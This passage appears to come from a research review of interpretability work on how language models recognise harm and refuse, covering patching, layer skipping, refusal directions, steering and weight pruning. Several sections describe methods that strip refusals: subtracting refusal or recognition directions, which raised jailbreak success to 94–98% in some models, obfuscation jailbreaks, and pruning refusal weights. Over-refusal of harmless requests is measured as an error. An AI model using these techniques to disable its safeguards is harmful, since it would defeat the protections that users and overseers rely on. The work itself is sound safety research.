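Specificity tests whether the MLPs favour refusal words after training or simply change all logits more strongly. Weng and colleagues repeated the calculation with 16 control vocabularies of the same size, half drawn at random and half also matched on the size of the vectors the model uses to score each token. They then divided the positive writing towards refusal words by the median for the controls. A value of 1 means no preference for refusal words, and base models had almost none. But the controls are a fairly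 weak comparison because random tokens rarely open a chat answer. A stricter one would use other words that post-training teaches models to start their answers with.

The researchers gave the instruct models prompts in their chat format but measured the base models at the last token of the input, which complicates the comparison. To see how much this mattered, they gave both models in each of six pairs the same plain-text input and measured them at the same token.

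| Model pair | Net MLP writing, base to instruct | Last quarter's share, base to instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 to 6.2 | 25% to 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 to 14.7 | 72% to 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 to 1.1 | 33% to 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 to 4.7 | 50% to 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 to 5.6 | 21% to 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 to 7.8 | 20% to 15% |

The rise in writing persisted in all six pairs, although it was small in two. The shift to late layers appeared in only two pairs, so it may depend on the chat format as much as on any change training made to the layers. The shift still describes how instruct models work in normal use, since people usually interact with them through a chat format.

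The control also gives some evidence that the roles of pretraining and alignment overlap. The Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 4.9, slightly more than the Gemma 2 9B instruct model. The comparison is rough because logits have a different scale in each model family, but this base model already favoured refusal words more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, at least, later training seems to have strengthened a link between harmfulness and refusal that began in pretraining. As with any comparison of base and instruct models, the safety examples in particular may not have caused the change.

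### Swapping signals between prompts

These comparisons cannot show that information in the attention outputs causes the MLPs to produce refusals, because the two could arise separately. In an appendix, Weng and colleagues tested the connection by patching, or replacing part of a model's computation on one prompt with the same part from another prompt. The main test used a matched pair of requests and had three steps.

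1. Run the harmful request and save the attention outputs from a few layers where harm is easy to read.
2. Run the harmless request, but replace its attention outputs in those layers with the saved ones. Record how far the final RES moves towards refusal.
3. Repeat the second step, but also reset the MLP outputs in some later layers to what they were in the ordinary run of the harmless request. Record how much of the shift disappears.

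The third step would change little if attention influenced refusal without involving those MLPs, and the shift would vanish if the influence ran entirely through them. The researchers made each replacement only at the token position just before the answer and also judged the full responses. The table gives the results for the four models that answered without reasoning first.

| Model | Share of the shift removed by resetting the MLPs | Harmless requests refused, out of 100: ordinary run | After the swap | After the swap and reset |
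|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82% | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 29 | 29 | 31 |

There is good evidence that later MLPs help cause refusal in Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. Inserting attention outputs from a harmful request made the models refuse harmless ones, and restoring a few later MLP outputs undid most of the effect. Resetting attention outputs in the same later layers worked less well. In a separate test on 50 new prompt pairs, resetting MLPs removed 27–83% of the shift toward refusal. Resetting attention removed at most 19%, and in two of the three models it made the shift larger.

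The particular layers mattered less than the type of module. When the researchers reset randomly chosen later MLPs, they still removed between 30% and 84% of the shift. Resetting the selected layers always removed more, but in Gemma the difference was as small as 2 percentage points. The refusal signal is apparently spread over many MLPs. This fits with the researchers' finding that swapping attention in a single layer moved the final score with little change in that layer's MLP.

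Qwen3.5-9B is an exception. The swap did not change how many harmless requests it refused, and the MLP reset removed little of the shift in its score. Its design also differs, with many layers using DeltaNet, a recurrent alternative to ordinary attention. The pathway found in the other three models may not be general. In models that reason before answering, the same swap barely changed behaviour, although their strongest refusal writing also comes just before the visible answer.

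The reverse swap was much less effective. Replacing a harmful request's attention outputs with those from its harmless partner raised the number of harmful requests answered from 4 to 22 out of 100 in Gemma, from 7 to 16 in Qwen3 and from 8 to 10 in Llama. Removing the signal from a few layers at one position was usually not enough to stop a refusal, perhaps because information about harm also arrives through other layers.

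The test does not isolate the effect of harmfulness, because a swapped attention output carries everything that distinguishes the two prompts at that point, including differences of topic. The test also used only instruct models, so although it helps explain how a trained model refuses, the evidence that training built the pathway still comes from comparing base and instruct models.

### Skipping a layer after harm is readable

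Some systems save computation by letting tokens skip layers. Researchers can use these systems as another way to test the link, by running or skipping a single layer without changing the model's weights or the prompt. Li and Harris (2026) did this in *SafeDepth* with FlexiDepth, a layer-skipping system built on the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. FlexiDepth can skip only layers 17 to 32.

Skipping layers raised the rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak, a benchmark that includes adversarial harmful requests, from 8.3% in the original model to 41.7%. Running all the layers while the model processed the prompt cut the rate to 9.6%. Running them all only while it wrote the answer left the rate at 36.4%. Most of the computation that prevented harmful answers therefore happened before the model began its response.

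The model retained information about harm. A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.946 at layer 16, before the first layer that FlexiDepth can skip. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a probe classed the hidden states at layer 20 as harmful, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

Li and Harris then changed the decision to run or skip one later layer. In one example, the layer-16 probe strongly marked a request for a fake news report about a disaster as harmful. The model refused the request when it ran layer 21 but wrote the report when it skipped that layer. In cases where two automatic judges agreed, skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer for six combinations of prompt and layer. Running a skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal.

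Another 170 refusals did not change, so a single layer was decisive in only about 3% of the refusals tested. A later layer can determine the outcome after harm is readable, but it usually doesn't do so alone. This agrees with the patching results, in which many MLPs contributed to refusal.

Some layers reduced harmful responses far more than others. On one set of WildJailbreak prompts, running either layer 18 or layer 20 during prompt processing lowered the rate of harmful responses from 50.0% to 21.9%. Running layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9%, and running layer 32 made no difference.

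Restoring the layers may have made the model more cautious in general, as well as more responsive to harm. Running every layer while the model processed the prompt, but not while it wrote its answer, also raised the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 12.0% to 27.6%. The rate was 7.2% when every layer ran throughout. The model was not originally trained to run layers in one phase and skip them in the other, so the size of these effects may not carry over to ordinary models.

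In a final experiment, Li and Harris changed the apparent harm of a request while keeping the task the same. They took the layer-16 hidden state from a request for a tutorial on exploiting security flaws and put it into a request for a tutorial on repairing them. The model began with "I am not capable of providing tutorials" but then discussed repairs. A random replacement of the same size did not produce the refusal-like opening. The experiment used only one prompt, but it suggests that a hidden state can contain a signal that promotes refusal and is partly separate from the model's representation of the task.

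### A refusal circuit in a production model

Most of this work concerns open models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters. One exception is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traces refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024. The model is closed, but the researchers could inspect it because they work at Anthropic.

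They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million features. These features are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they built an attribution graph, which shows how strongly features influence one another and the next token. Claude's refusals usually start with "I", so they traced backwards from that token.

In the graph for a direct request for bomb-making instructions, the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. These features and the word "make" activated features for making a bomb, which then activated features for requests about dangerous weapons. Together with features for a human-assistant conversation, these activated general features for harmful requests and refusals, which promoted "I". Recognition can also require an inference. The model would write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or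 with ammonia, but it refused to write one for using them together, because the mixture produces a toxic gas.

Lindsey and colleagues found two connected groups of features across many prompts. One group responded to particular dangers, mostly in text like that used for pretraining. It fed into a second group that responded to many kinds of harmful request, typically in conversations with an assistant. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches the model many separate categories of harm, and that fine-tuning then links these into general harmful-request features that trigger refusal.

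This hypothesis would refine Zhou and colleagues' account, because fine-tuning would partly create the general category of a harmful request. The hypothesis is compatible with probes working well on base models, since a linear probe can add up many separate signals, such as one for weapons and another for fraud, even if the model never combines them.

The evidence for the fine-tuning part is indirect. Feature sets trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. But that text has few conversations in which an assistant refuses, so the method had little chance of finding those features even if they existed.

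The same paper includes a case in which the model recognised a harmful request late. The researchers used an obfuscation jailbreak, a prompt that conceals the dangerous word, and the model began to comply before refusing partway through its answer. The attribution graph suggested that the model complied at first because it had not recognised the request as harmful. It had assembled the hidden word piece by piece as it wrote, without first forming an internal representation of the whole word.

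Even after writing the word, the model did not refuse immediately. Features related to harmful requests were only weakly active, apparently because the model had not connected the word with the request for instructions. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb at that point, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse at once. Without this intervention, those features reached about 80% of their usual strength only after the model had restated the request in its answer. The chance of refusing at that moment was still only about 5%, and the model refused at the start of the next sentence.

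The model failed twice in this response. At first it did not recognise the request, so this is a counterexample to the claim that models always recognise a request they fail to refuse. Later it did recognise the request but kept answering for a while, a delay the researchers attribute partly to pressure to finish a grammatical sentence.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a preliminary follow-up, describes a case in which the model refused a request after misreading what the user wanted. The user asked a harmless question about detecting a bomb, with spaces between the letters of "bomb", and the model replied that it would not give advice about creating explosives. The researchers tried such questions after studying the attribution graph for a harmful request, which asked how to make a bomb and spelled the word the same way. In that graph, features for "bomb" fed directly into harmful-request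 features, without any features specific to making one. Most of the remaining influence came from error terms, the part of the model's activity that the imitation network fails to capture, so the researchers could not find the underlying cause.

Lindsey and colleagues chose case studies in which their method worked. Their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given rather than explaining them. This is a serious gap here because Weng and colleagues found the clearest information about harm in attention outputs, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that attention mattered to the delayed refusal. The two studies agree that signals about harm feed a later stage that produces refusal, but they do not confirm each other's account of what each module does.

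### How far refusal words can measure refusal

The Refusal Writing Score depends on a list of words and on reading hidden states through the output vocabulary, and both choices affect what it can show.

The word list is easier to test. "I" can open a helpful answer as well as a refusal, and a model can decline without using any of the eight chosen tokens. Weng and colleagues tried three other lists on three models. One contained only "I", the first token of typical refusals. The other two contained the top three and top eight tokens that distinguished each model's actual refusals from its answers. Some of these tokens were odd, such as "or" for refusal and "sentence" for compliance, which suggests that the lists also picked up habits of phrasing.

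The main results hardly depended on the choice of list. With all four lists, the instruct models wrote more refusal evidence than the base models, and the MLPs wrote more than attention in 11 of 12 combinations of model and list. However, every list reflects how chat models refuse, so a base model that responded to a harmful request by scolding the user or changing the subject would score low. The base models' low scores therefore show that they do not connect harm strongly with these words, but they may connect it with some other response.

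Reading the middle layers is a harder problem. If one adds up the writing scores of all modules in all layers, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the first and last:

$$\sum_\ell \left(\mathrm{RWS}^A_\ell + \mathrm{RWS}^M_\ell\right) = \mathrm{RES}(x_L) - \mathrm{RES}(x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is the hidden state before the first layer and $x_L$ is the one after the last. In the chat format, $x_0$ at the final position is the same for every prompt, so it cancels in the comparison between harmful and harmless requests. The attention and MLP contributions therefore add up to the difference in the model's output. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attention contributed −0.05 and the MLPs 12.32, a total of 12.27.

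That total is reliable but not very informative. It is higher in instruct models largely because they open their answers to harmful requests with refusal words, which anyone can see in their outputs. The new information is how the total divides between attention and MLPs, and between early and late layers. Calculating this division requires applying the output conversion to hidden states in the middle of the network, where information is not necessarily stored in a form that the conversion can decode.

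A model could, for example, decide to refuse around layer 18 but represent that decision in a form unrelated to any particular word. If the last layers then translated it into "Sorry", they would appear to write the refusal. Some evidence fits this. With the alternative word lists, the largest MLP contribution usually came from the final layer. But when Li and Harris restored single layers, restoring layer 18 or 20 more than halved harmful responses, while restoring the final layer had no effect on them. The models and methods differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. The MLPs in the patching test were also mostly well before the end of the network, such as layers 32 to 35 of 48 in Gemma.

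The patching results are less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers also judged complete responses. They support the conclusion that later MLPs help turn attention outputs into refusals, whichever layer determines that the model will refuse. The rise in the last quarter's share from 23% to 64% is weaker evidence about where refusal is determined, since it could partly reflect where the refusal becomes readable as words.

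A model can also withhold an answer without using refusal words. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes 129 two-choice questions, each paired with a statement of harmful intent, for studying cases where Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds the correct answer by giving the wrong one. Such a response can look like ordinary compliance from its first token, so a score based on "Sorry" and "cannot" would miss it.

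## Whether harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

Recognition can be linked to refusal only if the two are different internal states. If they were one signal, recognising harm would itself be a tendency to refuse, and a jailbreak could succeed only by making a request look harmless. Much of the research up to 2024 made little distinction between the two. Newer experiments have separated them, although some also show that changing recognition can change refusal.

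### The refusal direction

The single-signal view drew support from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found, in each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, one direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. Erasing the direction from a model's hidden states suppressed its refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, notes that the original demonstration was in English.

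Many researchers assumed that this direction also represented harm. Zhao and colleagues point out that erasing it was sometimes interpreted as making the model represent the request as harmless. The assumption is understandable because researchers usually compute the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. A direction computed this way can mix harm with the coming refusal, as can a probe trained at the last template token. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts the prompts by the model's response instead, but this only partly separates harm from refusal, since most refused prompts are also harmful.

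### More than one refusal direction

Later work found that a model can have many refusal directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions with two properties instead of averaging hidden states. Adding more of such a direction should steadily raise the chance of refusal, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. Their models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

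The new directions had fewer side effects than the averaged ones. Removing the averaged direction from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing the new direction lowered it only to 67.9. The averaged direction therefore seems to include something besides refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found whole regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with $N$ dimensions consists of every combination

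$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

in which at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. The basis vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to one another. With two of them, for example, $b_1$ controls refusal, $b_2$ controls refusal, and so does every direction in between.

Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two basis vectors of a cone have a cosine of 0, yet both control refusal. A low cosine between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that they represent different concepts.

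A right angle between two directions is weak evidence that they work independently. Wollschläger and colleagues found that intervening on one direction can still affect the other, because later layers may combine the two. They proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction leaves the other unaffected across the layers. Several refusal directions met this standard.

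Refusal may also work somewhat differently when a request involves tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) computes one refusal direction for tool use and another that is neutral between tool use and conversation. As the researchers removed more of the neutral direction, refusal of tool-mediated requests failed before refusal of conversational requests in every model where both failed.

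All of this work splits refusal into parts but does not separate it from harmfulness, because the researchers used refusal to choose and test their directions. Separating the two requires prompts with one but not the other, such as harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues used such prompts with Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They first observed that the models refused 96–100% of harmful requests from AdvBench when the usual template tokens followed the request. Without these tokens, Llama 2 refused 85.3%, Qwen2 81.3% and Llama 3 only 58.9%. The requests were the same in both cases, which suggests that some of the computation behind refusal happens at the template tokens.

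The researchers therefore compared hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last template token. At each position and layer, they averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests to get one centre, $\mu_{\text{RH}}$, and those of accepted harmless requests to get another, $\mu_{\text{AH}}$. They scored the hidden state $h$ of any other prompt by

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{AH}})$$

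The score is positive when the prompt is closer to the refused harmful requests and negative when it is closer to the accepted harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, a hidden state with a cosine of 0.80 with the first centre and 0.65 with the second would have a score of 0.15.

The prompts that define the centres are either harmful and refused or harmless and accepted, so they cannot show whether the score reflects harmfulness or refusal. Prompts on which the model made a mistake can test this, because harmfulness and refusal don't match in them.

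| Prompts | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Prompts grouped mainly by harmfulness at the end of the request, whether or not the model later refused, and mainly by refusal at the last template token. The grouping by harmfulness held on average across the layers of all three models. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2.

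Zhao and colleagues also tested the two tokens before the last token of the request and every template token after it. When results were averaged over layers 9 to 20, only the last token of the request grouped both accepted harmful requests and refused harmless requests by their harmfulness in all three models.

This result is good evidence that hidden states at the last template token reflect refusal, but weaker evidence that those at the end of the request reflect harmfulness. The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, as did some of the accepted harmless prompts that defined the centre. Prompts from the same test suite may be close together because their wording is similar, a problem that undermined many early probes, so the claim about harmfulness needs support from an intervention. The claim about refusal is more secure because similar wording can't explain why the refused XSTest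 prompts moved to the other group at the last template token.

The scores of individual prompts also show that the two signals usually agree. Zhao and colleagues averaged each prompt's score over all layers, separately at each position, and called the results the model's beliefs about harmfulness and refusal. In Llama 2, the two rose together for ordinary prompts. But harmless prompts that the model refused had low harmfulness scores, and many harmful prompts that it accepted still had positive ones. Some jailbreaks produced a similar mismatch.

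### Steering with each direction

The next experiment steered harmless requests with either the harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the request, or the refusal direction, taken from the last template token.

Adding either direction could make a model refuse. On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9, its most effective layer, produced a 94% refusal rate, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 produced 100%. On Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

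This gap could measure how strongly a model links harmfulness to refusal. Adding the refusal direction promotes refusal directly, whereas adding the harmfulness direction works only if the model responds to perceived harm by refusing. On this reading, the link is strong in Llama 3 and weaker in the other two models. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that the harmfulness signal may sometimes not be enough to cause refusal.

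However, ordinary refusals don't fit this reading. Llama 2 refused every AdvBench request in its normal chat format, and Qwen2 refused 98%, slightly more than Llama 3. A real harmful request changes the hidden states in many layers, in ways that depend on its content, and adding one average vector at one layer may reproduce those changes poorly. The gap may therefore reflect how well the vector imitates a harmful request as much as how strongly the model connects harm with refusal.

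The directions were also only weakly aligned on Llama 2, with an average cosine of about 0.1. For comparison, the hidden states of new prompts had an average cosine with the refusal direction of 0.57 if the model refused them and −0.14 if it accepted them. Two random directions in Llama 2's 4,096-dimensional hidden space usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.1 suggests a weak relationship rather than none. The low cosine alone does not establish that one of these directions represents harm, because two directions at right angles can both control refusal.

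### A question that reverses the answers

When both directions lead to refusal, refusal rates cannot show what each direction represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a reply-inversion task. They gave the model a description of what a user wanted and asked whether the prompt could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In this task, judging the request harmful leads to "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse leads to "No".

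For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No". If adding a direction makes the request look harmful to the model, the answer should change to "Certainly". If the direction only promotes refusal, the answer should stay "No", because "No" resembles the start of a refusal. The table lists the predictions for each kind of steering and the results in Qwen2.

| Request | Steering | Answer if the direction represents harm | Answer if it represents refusal | Result |
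|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly | No | Moved to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No | Mostly stayed at "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | No | Certainly | Moved towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | No | Certainly | Moved to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | No | Certainly | Did not move to "No" |

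The results for both directions match the predictions. The most informative results are those where the answer changed, since a direction with no effect would also leave the answer unchanged. Subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request was especially informative. It moved the model towards saying that the request could cause harm, whereas subtracting a direction that represented harm should have made the request look even safer. Other versions of the question gave similar results, as did the other models, although the researchers had to adapt the wording because these small models sometimes ignored the question and responded to the original request.

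The researchers added the two directions to different tokens, which complicates the comparison. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the template tokens. When they added the refusal direction only to the tokens before the question, it had almost no effect. The refusal direction may therefore have influenced the answer partly because it was added right next to the answer.

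Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this in another experiment. They computed directions at several token positions and added all of them only to the tokens before the question. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the end of the request was the most effective at making harmless requests look harmful. This experiment kept the location of the intervention constant, but a direction taken from a template token may be less meaningful when added earlier in the text.

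The harmfulness direction also differed by type of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Subtracting this harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" for every harmful request in that category. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for 32% of the same requests, and subtracting the average direction across all categories did so for 52%.

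These numbers suggest that harmfulness is less unified in the model than refusal is. That would fit Lindsey and colleagues' account, in which many specific harm features feed a more general tendency to refuse. But the directions probably also encode topic. A direction that separates hateful requests from harmless ones will also capture the topic of hate, which would make it less similar to a direction for fraud even if the model represented the harmfulness of both identically.

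### Amplifying recognition

If harmfulness recognition causes refusal, strengthening it should produce more refusals. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing without Acting* on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They separated recognition from refusal by disabling the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module) that mattered most to refusal.

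Let $D_{\text{on}}$ be the difference between the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts in the ordinary model, and $D_{\text{off}}$ the same difference with those heads disabled. The directions that Wu and colleagues obtained from linear probes are approximately

$$v_H \propto D_{\text{off}}, \qquad v_R \propto D_{\text{on}} - D_{\text{off}}$$

The recognition axis, $v_H$, captures the difference between harmful and harmless prompts that remains when the refusal heads are excluded. The execution axis, $v_R$, captures what those heads add for harmful prompts beyond what they add for harmless ones.

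In one test, the researchers kept the refusal heads disabled and added the recognition axis, scaled by up to 20. The responses became more explicit and toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at 0%. This is evidence against the recognition axis itself being a refusal signal. It is much weaker evidence about whether recognition and refusal are linked, because the refusal rate would also stay at 0% if recognition caused refusal through the disabled heads.

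Another experiment in the paper, which left the heads intact, tests the link better. Wu and colleagues wrote 100 ambiguous prompts, half for stories and half for instructions, and counted how often each model gave them a harmful interpretation. They then added the recognition axis.

| Model | Harmful interpretations before steering | After steering | Refusals among those after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
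| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 96% | 93.8% |

In Mistral and Qwen, induced recognition nearly always led to refusal. Before steering, neither model refused any of the prompts it interpreted harmfully, but afterwards Mistral refused about 69 of the 100 and Qwen about 90. This is strong evidence for a causal link, and it fits poorly with the paper's broader claim that changing recognition alters understanding without triggering refusal.

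Llama usually wrote something dark or harmful and added a warning. A weak link between harmfulness and refusal could explain this, but so could the prompts. A story can become menacing without becoming something a model should refuse, and the researchers note that the inputs did not technically break the rules. In their examples, Llama refused after steering when the prompt asked for instructions.

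When Wu and colleagues suppressed the recognition axis, the attack success rate on JailbreakBench rose from 44% to 98% in Mistral and from 18% to 94% in Qwen, but only from 2% to 24% in Llama. Suppressing recognition thus removed refusal in the models where adding recognition had produced it. Llama's low rate is harder to interpret because the intervention may have damaged the model's ability to write a coherent harmful answer.

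Adding the execution axis to ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset raised the refusal rate from 0% to 96% in Llama, 42% in Mistral and 18% in Qwen. With a different set of ordinary requests, the rates were 64%, 6% and 28%. In Qwen, the axis meant to represent refusal triggered refusal less often than the one meant to represent recognition, although the two were tested on different prompts.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite ranking. In their experiment, a harmfulness direction caused many refusals in Llama 3 and relatively few in Qwen2. Wu and colleagues used newer versions of both models, different prompts and a different method for finding the directions, and any of these could explain the reversal. Steering results therefore do not yet reliably measure how strongly harmfulness and refusal are linked in a model family.

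### Removing weights instead of signals

Steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead set selected weights to zero and checked which abilities survived, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Qwen2.5 instruct models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

To find weights that support harmful answers, they gave each weight $W$ a score averaged over many harmful responses:

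$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a harmful response, which is higher when the model assigns the response a lower probability. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by approximately $-I(W)$, so removing a weight with a strongly negative score would make the model less likely to write the response. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except for those that were also important for ordinary tasks.

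They needed to remove only about 0.0005–0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000–80,000 in the Llama model. This reduced the harmfulness of that model's responses under a jailbreak from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Weights chosen for one type of harm, such as malware, also supported others, such as hate speech. Most general abilities remained, but instruction following got worse.

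Orgad and colleagues then asked whether writing harmful content was separate from refusing requests and from detecting and explaining harm. They measured detection by asking the model whether a request was harmful. They measured explanation by having another model rate, from 1 to 5, how well it explained why. The table covers Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, using the less aggressive of two methods for removing refusal.

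| Model and ability removed | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests detected | Harmless requests called harmful | Explanation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 85% | 99% | 2% | 4.6 |
| Llama, harmful generation | 99% | 100% | 32% | 4.2 |
| Llama, refusal | 6% | 99% | 39% | 3.0 |
| Qwen, none | 100% | 99% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Qwen, harmful generation | 100% | 90% | 8% | 3.9 |
| Qwen, refusal | 4% | 63% | 0% | 3.7 |
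| Qwen, detection | 81% | 0% | 0% | 4.5 |

The clearest separation is between writing harmful content and detecting it. After losing most of its ability to write harmful answers, each model still identified at least 90% of harmful requests. To measure detection, however, the researchers had to bypass refusal, because the altered models often declined to answer questions about harm. Qwen refused 91% of the detection questions. Llama refused 70% of harmless requests for financial advice, up from 2% before the alteration. The weights that support harmful generation therefore also seem to limit refusal.

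Refusal and detection were less clearly separate. Llama still detected 99% of harmful requests after losing nearly all of its refusals, but it also called 39% of harmless requests harmful, which makes the result weaker evidence of recognition without refusal. Removing refusal from Qwen lowered detection to 63%, and the more aggressive removal method lowered it to 18%.

In the opposite test, the researchers removed detection from Qwen. The model then classified 99% of harmful requests as harmless but still refused 81% of them. If refusal depended on the ability to answer questions about harm, it should have fallen much further. But the researchers did not test whether hidden states still marked the requests as harmful, so the model may still have recognised the harm and lost only the ability to report it. They could not run the same test on Llama because every attempt to remove detection also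 damaged its factual knowledge and the coherence of its answers.

The sets of weights for the four abilities hardly overlapped, with any two sharing less than 3.3% of the weights in either. But removing one set can affect an ability that relies mainly on another, as the changes in detection show. Little overlap between weights, like a low cosine between directions, shows that two things are distinct but not whether one depends on the other.

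Refusal was also easier to locate than harmful generation. Removing refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers had about the same effect as removing them from the whole model, but no comparably short range had this effect for harmful generation. This result and Weng and colleagues' evidence that many later MLPs contribute to refusal can both be true if the refusal signal first passes through a short range of essential layers and many later layers then turn it into words.

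The study also suggests that safety training may reorganise how a model produces harmful answers, as well as change whether it refuses. When the loss of accuracy on trivia questions was limited to 5 percentage points, removing weights reduced harmful generation by 92.2% in the Llama instruct model but by only 47.5% in its base model. In OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, the reduction rose from 38.5% after supervised tuning to 94.1% after preference training, with refusal disabled and a permitted loss of 10 points. Orgad and colleagues say that only a controlled experiment could show that alignment caused the change.

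### The effects of position, depth and model

Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof, based on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024. The separation may look different in larger or newer models. There is some evidence that the contrast between the two positions is more general, since Mishra and colleagues saw a similar one in their 15 instruct models.

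A more basic problem is that Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. The two directions could differ partly because the model stores the same information differently at each position. A fairer test would compare both concepts at the same token, for example by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts that the model refused. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 result of this kind by Siu and colleagues, who found that the difference between refused harmful prompts and refused harmless ones at the last template token did not reliably cause refusal. Because the model refused both sets of prompts, this result supports the distinction between harmfulness and refusal.

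The position where refusal is measured also varies between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* measures it at the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B but five tokens from the end in Llama-3.1-8B, at the end-of-turn marker that immediately follows the user's request. A usable refusal signal may therefore appear only one token after the point where Zhao and colleagues looked for harmfulness, so the last template token is better seen as a convenient place to measure refusal than as the place where refusal begins.

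How separate the two signals are also depends on the layer. Wu and colleagues found that the cosine between their two axes was about −0.9 in early layers and approached the level of random directions in deep layers. They describe this as a change from a reflex, in which the signals are tightly coupled, to dissociation.

However, the definitions of the two axes could by themselves produce some of the opposition in early layers. $D_{\text{off}}$ enters $v_H$ with a plus sign and $v_R$ with a minus sign, so the axes will tend to point in opposite directions wherever $D_{\text{on}}$ is small or unrelated to $D_{\text{off}}$. This objection applies less to the fall towards a random level in deep layers, but that fall still doesn't show that recognition has stopped influencing refusal. In Mistral and Qwen, adding the recognition axis caused refusals even though its deep-layer cosine with the execution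 axis was close to that of random directions.

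## Why refusal is concentrated in the first words of a response

Shallow alignment is concentrated in the first few tokens after the chat template. This could be a serious weakness if a model cannot recover from a harmful opening. But any sound refusal also begins at the first word, so early concentration alone does not prove that the alignment is flawed.

### Where aligned and base models differ

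The main evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, in which Qi, Panda and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the instruct models made from them. They took 330 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer from a compromised version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had both models predict every token of the answer. At position $k$ they computed the KL divergence

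$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

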